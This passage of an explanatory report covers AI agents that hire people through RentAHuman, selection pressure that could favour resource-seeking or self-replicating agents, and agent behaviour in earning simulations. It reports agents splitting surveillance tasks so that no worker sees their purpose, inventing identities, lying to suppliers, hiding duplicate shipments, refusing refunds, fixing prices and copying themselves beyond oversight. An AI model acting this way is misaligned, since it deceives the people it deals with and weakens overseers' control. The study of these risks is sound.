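The German newspaper Die Zeit reached an even harsher conclusion, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). Researcher Christopher Helm downloaded the site's unprotected data, in which every profile showed zero bookings and more than 400,000 of about 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This account is second-hand, and Artificial Studio had a commercial motive for telling it, since it used the story to advertise the AI tools it sells. The booking figures may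 also leave out some work, because clients can post a job for applicants instead of booking a worker directly, and the figures might count only direct bookings. Semafor mentions one agent that paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low at a convention it was helping to run.

Artificial Studio concludes that RentAHuman's founders only wanted to sell the domain name at a profit, but the company looks more like a small startup searching for customers. Although one founder boasted about the domain's value, the company later joined Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new startups. In its Y Combinator launch post, *RentAHuman*, the company describes collecting data for AI and robotics firms and helping with an AI-managed laundromat, but it published no count of completed jobs.

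The founder's profile there also claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Workers could pay $10 a month for "verification", which was supposed to make agents more likely to see them, so 2,000 subscribers would account for the whole sum even if no agent had hired anyone.

#### Two days of gig work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money on RentAHuman in its first weeks. His article, which Ars Technica also carried as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), reports that he offered to work for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened when he applied for jobs himself. He never heard back about a $10 job to listen to a podcast and post about it. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office.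 When he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

Rogers then agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a cab to collect them, and the contact changed the meeting point during the ride. At the new place, someone told him the flyers weren't ready. He earned nothing in two days, and every job turned out to be advertising for an AI startup.

Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 job to pick up a parcel attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. This suggests a shortage of clients who follow through rather than of people willing to work.

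#### How many of the clients are agents?

Of the 303 listings, 204 were posted through the ordinary website and 99 through connections meant for software. Mehta and Deshkumar call 99 a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also operate the website. The number posted by AI agents could be lower than 99, because a person or a simple script can also use a software connection. The share of listings posted through software connections fell to about 24% after the launch week.

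Mehta and Deshkumar found good evidence that programs posted many of these listings. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another client told workers to send their results to an address that only the client's own computer could reach. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as a sign of a fully automated process. It probably is, but because workers could not have used the address, the process may also have been broken, which would fit what Brown saw on Upwork.

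Much of the visible activity was promotion. According to Futurism, holding signs in public became the site's usual job. In one example, a man in Tokyo held a poster announcing that an AI had hired him to hold it. Artificial Studio also describes Die Zeit's investigation of Memeothy, a bot famous for hiring people. Three of its supposed workers said they had contacted the bot first, through private messages on X. Its replies to the newspaper took more than a week, which suggests a person was writing them.

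This is strong evidence that few agents were hiring in early 2026, but weaker evidence about what will happen when agents have useful jobs to offer, because workers have already signed up and the hiring software already exists.

### Splitting a job so that no worker sees its purpose

Semafor describes an old worry among AI safety activists that an agent without a body could still be dangerous if it paid people to act for it. People could refuse to take part in anything terrible, but only if they could tell what they were taking part in.

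JURIST gives the example of a client who wants to know where a certain person goes every day. The client's agent asks one worker to note when someone leaves a building in the morning. It asks a second worker to photograph another address in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is outside a house at night. Each job looks ordinary, and no worker knows about the others, so only the agent and the client can put the answers together.

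People can split jobs like this without AI, and criminals often do, but an agent makes it much less work. A human organiser has to write each task, answer questions and track the results, while an agent could do this for hundreds of workers at once. An agent might even split a job with no harmful intent, because small, clear tasks are the easiest to hand over.

The nearest thing to this in the RentAHuman listings is a set of seven jobs posted by a system called GroundAssist, which asked people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and report back to a program. Mehta and Deshkumar class this as reconnaissance, since the workers could not see what the answers were for. Someone could use the same method to find out when a guard goes home, but there is no sign that anyone meant the library harm. Their categories are broad. For example, they describe an order for a cold soft drink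 as a timed delivery to a specific person in Barcelona.

Splitting a job also creates a risk for whoever does it, because every extra worker might get suspicious. If each of 100 workers had an independent 1% chance of reporting a task, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 63%. The report might not achieve much, because the worker could only say that someone had paid for a photo of a building. The platform is better placed because it can see every job an account posts, even when the account changes its display name, as one on RentAHuman did twice. An agent could spread the jobs over many accounts or platforms, but it would then need a way to pay on each.

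#### Would workers refuse?

Some workers would refuse suspicious jobs, but such listings on RentAHuman still attracted dozens of applications. One client offered $60 an hour for someone to pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings, and asked for discretion. A related listing from the same client received 72 applications, and a job creating email accounts in bulk received 87. Some applicants may not have read the details or may have backed out later. Still, a plan that relies on workers to refuse suspicious jobs has to allow for people who badly need the money.

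Both of those clients used the ordinary website, so they were probably human. Human clients have long misused freelance platforms. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts. Their own tables disagree on whether RentAHuman had 35 or 51 abusive listings, which is 12% or 17% of the total. The two studies defined abuse differently, but the comparison gives no reason to think that a marketplace for agents attracts more abuse than one for people.

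Another reply to the worry is that payments leave records. JURIST reports that, according to RentAHuman's payment page, money moves through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Investigators could trace a payment to whoever funded the account, which should deter an operator who is using an agent to break the law. Records do less to stop an agent whose operator doesn't know what it is doing, because they are mostly useful after the harm. Stolen cards would make payments harder to trace, and cryptocurrency might too, although only 13 of the 303 listings were priced in it.

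### Who is the employer, and who is liable?

An agent cannot legally be anyone's employer, because it is not a legal person. JURIST argues that the worker's contract must be with someone else, such as the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform, and that the law has not settled which. In the lighthouse example, the operator seems the obvious answer because the account is in the operator's name, but a worker may have trouble finding out who that is. RentAHuman labelled the client as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software connections.

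An agent might also act for a company, which can make contracts and face lawsuits. In a 1986 thought experiment described in JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its staff with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. A worker could sue such a company for unpaid wages, but might find that no person had made any of its decisions.

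Courts already disagree about whether people who work through human-run platforms count as employees. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their work. An appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST suggests that agents strengthen the case for employment, because they specify tasks exactly and leave workers little room for judgment. This may be true of someone who takes orders from the same agent every day, but it is less convincing for someone hired to take a single $10 photo, because there is hardly any relationship to regulate.

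Criminal liability for an unlawful task generally depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness. A worker who photographs a building without knowing why probably has none of these, but a worker who recognises a crime and continues cannot use the software as an excuse. The client in the surveillance example, who told the agent to find out everything about someone's routine, is just as guilty if the agent splits the job, although splitting it makes the client harder to catch.

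In the difficult case, an operator gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent devises an unlawful way to reach it and hires someone to carry it out. The operator never wrote or saw the instruction given to that person. JURIST describes this as a new gap in the law, because earlier tools did not routinely produce instructions that their operators could not foresee. The gap may narrow, because civil liability often depends on what a person should have foreseen, and each publicised incident makes it harder for an operator to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

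Workers can also have trouble getting jobs or being paid. A lawyer in Iran, who wrote the JURIST commentary, tried to register with RentAHuman and learned that its jobs were not available there. Escrow protects workers only after the client has formally accepted them, but some clients ask for proof of the work with the application. One of the two researchers who studied the listings applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

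## How could selection favour agents that seek resources?

Selection could make resource-seeking more common without any agent planning it, if agents that bring in more money run longer or people copy them more often. Selection does not depend on DNA, so much of what biologists know about evolution may apply to software.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied his conditions to AI. For agents that sell web pages, they would look like this:

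- **Variation.** The agents differ from each other. One stops when it has finished a job, while another keeps looking for more work and a bigger budget.
- **Inheritance.** Later agents resemble the ones they came from. If the second agent sets up a copy, the copy also keeps looking for more. The resemblance can be loose, and a developer who bases a new agent on last year's best seller meets the condition too.
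- **Differing rates of propagation.** Some kinds of agent leave more successors than others, perhaps because they can afford more servers or because more people download them.

Agents clearly vary, and software is easy to copy, so the third condition is the one in doubt. Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of it from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must be part of the reason that some individuals leave more descendants. If agents with cheerful names happened to belong to rich operators who made many copies of them, cheerful names would spread. They would not meet the stricter condition, though, because the names did not cause the copying.

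Selection favours resource-seeking only if the agents that seek more resources end up with more copies, and they could easily end up with fewer. An agent that keeps asking for a bigger budget may annoy its operator and get switched off. Selection would then make resource-seeking rarer.

### Inheritance through text files

Copying a leading AI model is difficult because the weights are huge and the company that owns them guards them. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) points out that an agent can copy itself without copying the model. The post is about OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. One OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a few text files that hold its instructions, personality and notes. These files total about 50 KB, roughly as much text as a long magazine article. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, about 20 million times as much.

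In the post's example, a woman asks her agent to copy itself while she sleeps. The agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its text files and starts the new agent. The two agents have the same personality and aims. Both buy their model calls from an AI company, so someone has to pay for the second one too.

A mutation here is any change to the agent's files, even a line that the agent adds to its notes. An agent's copy can inherit whatever the agent has written down, whereas animals generally don't pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Agents can also take text from unrelated agents, so a useful trick could spread through a population without anyone copying a whole agent.

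An agent can also change its copies deliberately. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* tells the story of an agent that wastes money by repeatedly trying the same failed fixes. When it sets up a copy, it adds an instruction to log every fix and stop before repeating one. The copy solves its first bug with half the tokens. An agent can try to pass on only useful changes in this way, whereas biological mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and evolution has to discard a great many bad ones.

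The essay describes its stories as parables, and a real agent might well learn the wrong lesson from one bad job. But if agents' lessons are right more often than random changes would be, the population should improve faster. Deliberate changes could also work against resource-seeking. An agent trained to stay within its task might find lines in its notes that encourage it to hoard money, and delete them before making a copy.

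### The Price equation

George Price, a population geneticist, found an equation for how selection changes the average of any trait. In its simplest form it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait. If z is 1 for an agent that seeks resources and 0 for one that does not, the average z̄ is the share of seekers in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation. w is the number of successors an agent has in the next generation, counting the agent itself if it is still running, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if seekers leave more successors on average than other agents do.

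In an invented population of 100 agents, ten are seekers. Each generation, the number of seekers is multiplied by 1.3 and the number of other agents by 1.1. The average w̄ is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.12, and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.3 − 1.1) = 0.018. Dividing the covariance by the average gives about 0.016, so the seekers' share rises from 10% to 11.6% in one generation.

| Generation | Seekers | Others | Seekers' share |
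|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 13 | 99 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 138 | 233 | 37% |
| 20 | 1,900 | 605 | 76% |

No agent in this example becomes greedier, and the other agents also increase, to nearly seven times their original number. The seekers take over only because they multiply a little faster. If a shortage of compute held the total number of agents at 100, the percentages would be the same, as long as the seekers kept the same relative advantage.

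Now suppose that a person has to approve every copy, and that people approve copies at a rate that makes both kinds of agent grow 1.1-fold per generation. The covariance is zero, and the seekers' share is still 10% after twenty generations or a thousand, because the number of copies an agent has no longer depends on its money. Approval would not help if people approved copies of whichever agents earned the most, and those were the seekers.

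The simple form assumes that successors have the same trait as the agents they came from. The full equation adds a second term for changes along the way:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

In the second term, Δz is the average difference between an agent and its successors, and E is the average over all agents. If edits removed the trait from about 14% of the seekers' successors each generation, this term would cancel the first, and the share would stay at 10%. So fairly modest correction could offset selection of this strength.

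The growth rates are made up because there are no good measurements to use. The equation shows how quickly a small advantage compounds, but we don't yet know whether resource-seeking agents have one.

### Traits that nobody rewards

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on real AI agents. In each run, twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each problem.

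Every agent started with 1,000 units of simulated money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it. They picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude reword its prompt, and gave the result to the new agent. A third, neutral version had no money. In it, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and reworded the prompts of randomly chosen ones.

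| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could have planned this. When tokens cost money, the surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

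Accuracy collapsed in that market even though nothing rewarded wrong answers. Models that write out their working use more tokens and get more sums right, so selection for short answers also made wrong answers more common. Resource-seeking might spread in the same way. For example, if persistence makes agents profitable, and persistent agents also tend to seek more resources than their task requires, operators who copy profitable agents will get more resource-seeking without asking for it. The experiment didn't test this, because its agents had no resources to seek.

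Even in the last round, the average agent in the token market spent 160 units to earn 100. Selection had reduced the agents' costs but had not made them profitable, and the population survived only because each new agent brought in another 1,000 units. Agents can therefore be under selection long before they can support themselves, as long as someone keeps funding them. Users' deposits sustained the agents on Build or Die in the same way.

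By the end of the neutral version, the surviving agents descended from an average of only 6.7 of the original twenty, purely by luck. So if most agents online had a few common ancestors, that alone would not prove that the ancestors had any advantage. The average in the token market was 1.3, which is much stronger evidence of selection. Accuracy in the neutral version also rose a good deal, though with ten runs this could be chance. If the rise was real, Claude's rewording improved the prompts without selection, which is the kind of change that the second term of the Price equation covers.

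### Who does the selecting?

One form of selection happens without anyone deciding which agents multiply. An agent that earns more than it spends can rent another server and start a copy of itself. Automaton already includes the software for this. But none of the trials described so far produced a line of agents that supported itself with money from ordinary customers. This kind of selection has happened in at least one public experiment, Spore.fun, where the money came from speculators.

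At the next level, operators and customers select agents. An operator might try ten sets of instructions, drop the eight that lose money and copy the other two. This is almost certainly happening now, although hardly anyone seems to have measured it. Users of Build or Die switched off agents that disappointed them, and *Personality Self-Replicators* reports 51,000 forks (copies that people can modify) of OpenClaw.

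It's unclear whether selection by operators favours resource-seeking. An operator cares about profit after costs, so they are likely to switch off an agent that runs up large bills, but they have much less reason to drop one that gets more money out of other people. Selection by operators may therefore produce agents that spend the operator's money carefully but try to take as much as they can from everyone else.

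Developers add a third level of selection when they train a model to behave more like its most successful runs. A change to the model affects every agent that uses it, so this level could easily outweigh the other two. Developers train models to succeed at tasks, and a high score on the Remote Labor Index is now worth advertising. But they rarely publish exactly what they reward, so it is hard to tell whether any of them trains on the money that agents earned. They also train models not to lie or overstep their permissions, which should work against this selection.

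### Spore.fun

Spore.fun began in December 2024 as an attempt to make AI agents support themselves financially and create new agents. A team at Phala Network, which supplies secure servers, built it and advertised it as the Hunger Games for AI agents. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) draws on four months of the original agent's posts, payments traced on the blockchain and interviews with two of the developers.

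Each agent launched its own joke currency, promoted it on X and paid for its server out of the proceeds. If the currency reached a total market value of $500,000, the agent could produce child agents. If the currency didn't reach that value in time, for instance within 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down. Each child received its parent's settings with some random changes, for example to how often it posted or the tone of its prompts.

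The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025, none of the thirteen descendants was still running. The original was, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

This formally satisfied all three of Lewontin's conditions: the settings varied, the children inherited them, and some agents had more children than others. But there is little evidence that the settings had much effect on which agents had children. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's currencies almost as soon as they existed, before either agent could have shown much ability. Hu and Rong concluded that hype could matter more than anything in the agents' code.

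The $500,000 threshold therefore seems to have measured mostly speculation. Some agents may have been better than others at attracting attention, but fourteen agents during a craze for joke currencies are too few to separate skill from luck.

Human programmers also intervened to protect the agents, which is the main reason the agents ended up better defended. Trading bots had wiped out one early generation by watching the wallets that paid for new launches and buying up each new currency as soon as it appeared. The developers rewrote the launch procedure, then rewrote it again because the new version annoyed honest buyers.

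The agents Adam and Eve had identical code but soon posted different views about their children. Adam wanted the children to have no features that let humans interact with them, while Eve welcomed suggestions from the public. Hu and Rong attribute this difference to the experiences stored in each agent's memory. If so, agents can start to vary without any change to their settings. One of the developers then turned the disagreement into separate rules for the two families, so it is unclear how much of their parents' views the descendants would have inherited without help.

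Spore.fun also provides little evidence about whether resource-seeking spreads, because its designers had built every agent to raise money. Selection cannot make a trait more common when every agent already has it. At most, it could have favoured better ways of raising money.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish agents

Hendrycks wrote before any of these experiments, and his argument covers AI in general. He thinks that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

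Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected, so it will sometimes make money where the first cannot. If other companies copy whichever agent earns more, the looser instruction spreads, even to companies that would have preferred the stricter one.

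That works only if cheating is profitable, which depends largely on how quickly it is punished. An honest agent may keep its clients for years, while a dishonest one has to give refunds and gets bad reviews and bans. In the parable about self-sustaining agents, one agent learns to take a 20% advance and vanish, and it copies itself dozens of times before the platforms notice. An agent that needed a year to make one copy would probably be caught first.

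Hendrycks's appendix also distinguishes selfishness from hoarding. If one agent saves $200 and another with the same sum gives $50 to each of three new copies, the second will spread faster, at least if $50 is enough to keep a copy running. Selection would therefore favour agents that gather resources and then spend them on copies. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, gives an agent a reason to make copies only if they help with its goal.

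Hendrycks concludes that nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. Some readers will object that it is artificial selection, like breeding cows, because people choose which AI systems to build. He replies that competitive pressure leaves people little real choice. A manager who picks the most profitable agent because rivals will do the same is passing that pressure on.

Hendrycks's argument seems too broad. By the same reasoning, a supermarket that stocks the apples its customers buy is carrying out natural selection, which may be true but is no reason to worry about apples. He even counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone without a job. His point about pressure is still a good one where competition is fierce and buyers look only at price.

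### An economy of machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) built an economic model of a related worry. Firms own machines, and each machine runs software that divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. The software first builds a fixed number of new machines and installs itself on each one. Machines need replacing each period, so a machine that builds exactly one successor keeps the stock steady and leaves the rest of its output for people.

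Suppose every machine produces three units a period, enough for one successor and two units of goods. A small copying error creates a machine that builds 1.1 successors on average and makes 1.9 units of goods. Its owner may hardly notice, but after twenty generations it has about 6.7 descendants on average, while a normal machine has one. If nothing stops them, the faulty machines outnumber the normal ones, and the next error can produce something slightly worse.

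Prices might stop these machines from spreading. If buyers know exactly what software a machine runs, they will pay nothing for one that builds too many successors, so its owner has no reason to supply the electricity it needs to build them. Ely and Szentes prove that a market with perfect information can stay efficient in this way. If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, and the faulty machines outcompete the others.

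The main result covers the realistic case in between, where buyers see an imperfect measure of how many machines each machine has built. However accurate that measure is, the only stable outcome is one in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing. Very small errors cause this. As an error gets smaller, the reproductive advantage it gives a machine shrinks in proportion, but the price penalty shrinks much faster because the faulty machine becomes so hard to tell from a normal one. There is therefore always an error small enough that the advantage outweighs the penalty.

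This result depends on strong assumptions. People in the model can decide only how much electricity each machine gets and cannot rewrite the software. A real operator can wipe an agent and reinstall a clean version, which would undo many small errors at once. The result also describes where the economy is stable, but not how long it takes to get there. An agent with an advantage of 0.1% per generation would need about 690 generations to double its numbers relative to the rest.

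The model fits best where agents copy themselves for a long time and nobody compares the copies with the original. Checking agents by their results could then miss the small changes that matter.

### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think those conditions are too easy to meet. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced obedient animals. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on what the selection rewards and who controls reproduction. Evolution is less Darwinian the more someone with foresight directs it, and people can select for obedience.

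Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people already select for AI systems that are helpful and do as they are told, because companies, regulators and customers all want them. When a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it, so deception makes a model less likely to leave successors. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose coding agents rewrite their own code, keeps the versions that do best on tests that people chose.

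In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They drew much the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But they found the comparison with farm animals too reassuring, because selecting cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, while selecting AI systems for intelligence might.

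Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. The comparison is not very reassuring for agents with wallets, because a chess computer can only play chess.

Müller and his co-authors also argued that control is already spread among many people. Anyone can copy and alter an open model or an agent template, and users may select for traits that the developer tried to remove. Boudry replies that dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, and that differences in breeders' tastes make AI systems less likely to all turn out alike. This is probably right for agents in general, but the argument is weaker for agents built to make money, because nearly all of their operators want more money even if their other preferences differ.

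In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even when people control it, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, pointed out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But mistakes can multiply much faster with AI agents, because an operator can start a thousand copies of a faulty agent in an afternoon, while a dog breeder's mistake produces one bad litter.

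#### How many generations would it take?

Boudry thinks that a drive for dominance or self-preservation would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In the invented example, resource-seeking agents grew from a tenth of the population to three quarters in twenty generations. These claims are compatible because the example begins with ten agents that already seek resources, and selection can make an existing trait common much faster than it can build a complicated one from nothing.

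The quick case seems more relevant to agents that run on language models. The models can already interpret an instruction to gather as much money as possible, and that instruction can be a single line in a text file. Selection would only have to keep the line. Pilgrim and colleagues needed just 25 rounds to turn a plain arithmetic prompt into instructions to stay silent. Boudry may well be right that a drive that survived a change of instructions would take much longer to develop.

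There is also older evidence about selection without a breeder. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for compute, in the form of memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs to reproduce. The NESS (2026) quotes Müller and his co-authors as saying that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. But Tierra stopped producing novelty after a while, as Hu and Rong note, and its programs never left the simulation.

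#### When each account applies

Selection of AI agents resembles domestication when a person decides which agents to copy, can see how they behave and is willing to reject a profitable one. A developer that withdraws a model because it deceives customers acts like a breeder, and most commercial agents today come from developers who at least try to do this. Selection is more like natural selection once agents pay for their own copies and nobody checks them.

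Many operators may fall somewhere in between. If an operator copies whichever agent earned the most last month, without checking how it made the money, their only control is being able to switch the agents off. Hendrycks's account fits that operator better than Boudry's does, although an operator can at least be persuaded, fined or sued.

Boudry expects some AI systems to eventually escape human control and reproduce on their own, by accident or because someone releases them. He doubts this would end in catastrophe, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as do Müller and his co-authors, who disagree with him mainly about how close such agents are.

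Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems without a way to measure it. For agents with wallets, a regulator could first count the copies that start running without a person's approval, then check whether the agents that earn more start more of them.

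## Does pressure to earn change how agents behave?

Selection works on many agents over time, but pressure to earn might also change what a single agent does. If an agent lies to a customer after someone threatens to shut it down, it may just be obeying a harsh instruction, it may have learned during training that lying is rewarded, or it may be trying to make more money than anyone asked it to. Rewriting the instruction can fix only the first problem. Researchers have studied all three, mostly in simulations, and the agents often suspect that they are in one.

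### Earn or die

After reading a scenario about rogue agents, Paras Chopra tested how current agents would behave in it. He describes the 2026 trial in *Asking agents to make money to survive*, on his blog Inverted Passion. He told an agent to make money "by any means necessary" and deposit it in a Bitcoin wallet. Every $100 would earn it another million tokens, and it would die if it ran out.

Chopra thought it irresponsible to try this on the real internet, so he had a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulate it. The agent could run commands, search the web, open pages, send email and use its wallet. Terra generated a plausible response to each action and kept track of earlier ones, so a file the agent saved was still there later.

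In one of the two main runs, the agent had 10,000 tokens left, or roughly 7,500 words. It kept checking its balance, grouped its actions to save tokens and dropped any plan that needed more tokens than it had. It repeatedly reminded itself to stay lawful and ethical, regardless of what the instruction said. Near the end, having earned nothing, it wrote that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems".

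The agent in the other run had a million tokens and looked into many ways of earning before it tried any. When a site for online workers asked for its real identity, it invented a name, birth date, US address, phone number and education. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job, citing work experience it had no basis for claiming. Some of its work was honest, such as five answers it submitted for a possible $10 tip, but none of the answers were approved. It had earned nothing when it reached Chopra's limit of fifty turns.

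Two runs are too few to show that a bigger budget made the second agent less honest. The same model can act differently each time, so another agent with 10,000 tokens might have lied. The second agent also lasted long enough to fill in more forms, which gave it more chances to lie. A fair test would run each budget many times and count lies per opportunity. Chopra calls the runs exploratory.

The trial also doesn't show what effect the threat of death had, because both agents received it. Chopra had told them to use any means, so the invented identity could have been obedience. The trial does show that an agent can turn down chances to cheat even under that instruction.

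### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in business, has put far more models under pressure to earn. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it also faces daily fees and suppliers who try to cheat it. In a second version, the arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. The instructions have included "do whatever it takes", which is nearly as harsh as Chopra's.

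In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported the following average balances after a year, along with what the models did to get there:

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
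| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

Most of the lies were about prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

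Some people will not find the agents' bluffs about rival quotes very alarming, because plenty of human buyers do the same. Other behaviour is harder to excuse. When suppliers sent Grok 4.7 the same shipment twice, it hid the fact and wrote in its notes that hiding duplicate shipments was its policy. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to pull from sale.

#### Cartels and refunds

In the arena, agents can make more money by agreeing not to undercut each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

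These agreements often fail. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which the agents all bought drinks for $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent cut can raise profit a lot. If three machines split 300 sales at $2.15, each makes a profit of about $65. A machine that charges $2.14 and takes all 300 sales makes $192.

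TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point, Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar agreements. It paid its customers $8.54 over six arena games. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, promised customers refunds that it never paid. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 made no such false promises but ignored complaints that deserved a refund.

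Behavior has shown no steady trend from one model to the next. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and found no cases of the deception those models had shown. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial step back. In separate business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains part of the difference, but a larger share of them were also about coordination. By September, Opus 5.5 was considering collusion and rejecting it, about thirty times in all.

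#### Does dishonesty pay?

A single lie can be profitable, as when a supplier matched the false soda price, but lying and earnings are much less closely connected over a whole year. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, while Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and earned the least of the five models in the table.

The better-behaved Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, but honesty doesn't explain most of its mistakes. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged too much for Coke. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and lying might have helped it get better ones. Testing that would require running the same model with and without permission to lie.

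The results also don't show how much of the misconduct comes from the pressure. All the models were told to make as much money as possible, so the differences in the table come from the models. GPT-6 Astra's results show that this instruction doesn't make lying inevitable, but the runs didn't test whether Grok 4.7 would be honest if told to make a modest profit and deal fairly.

### Real shops

Agents running real shops have mostly been too generous rather than too ruthless. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic had an agent run an office shop, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent still let staff talk it into bad deals, gave away a tungsten cube and lost money.

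The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable in its second phase, although people could still manipulate it. The agent got software to track customers, and the project expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by late in this phase.

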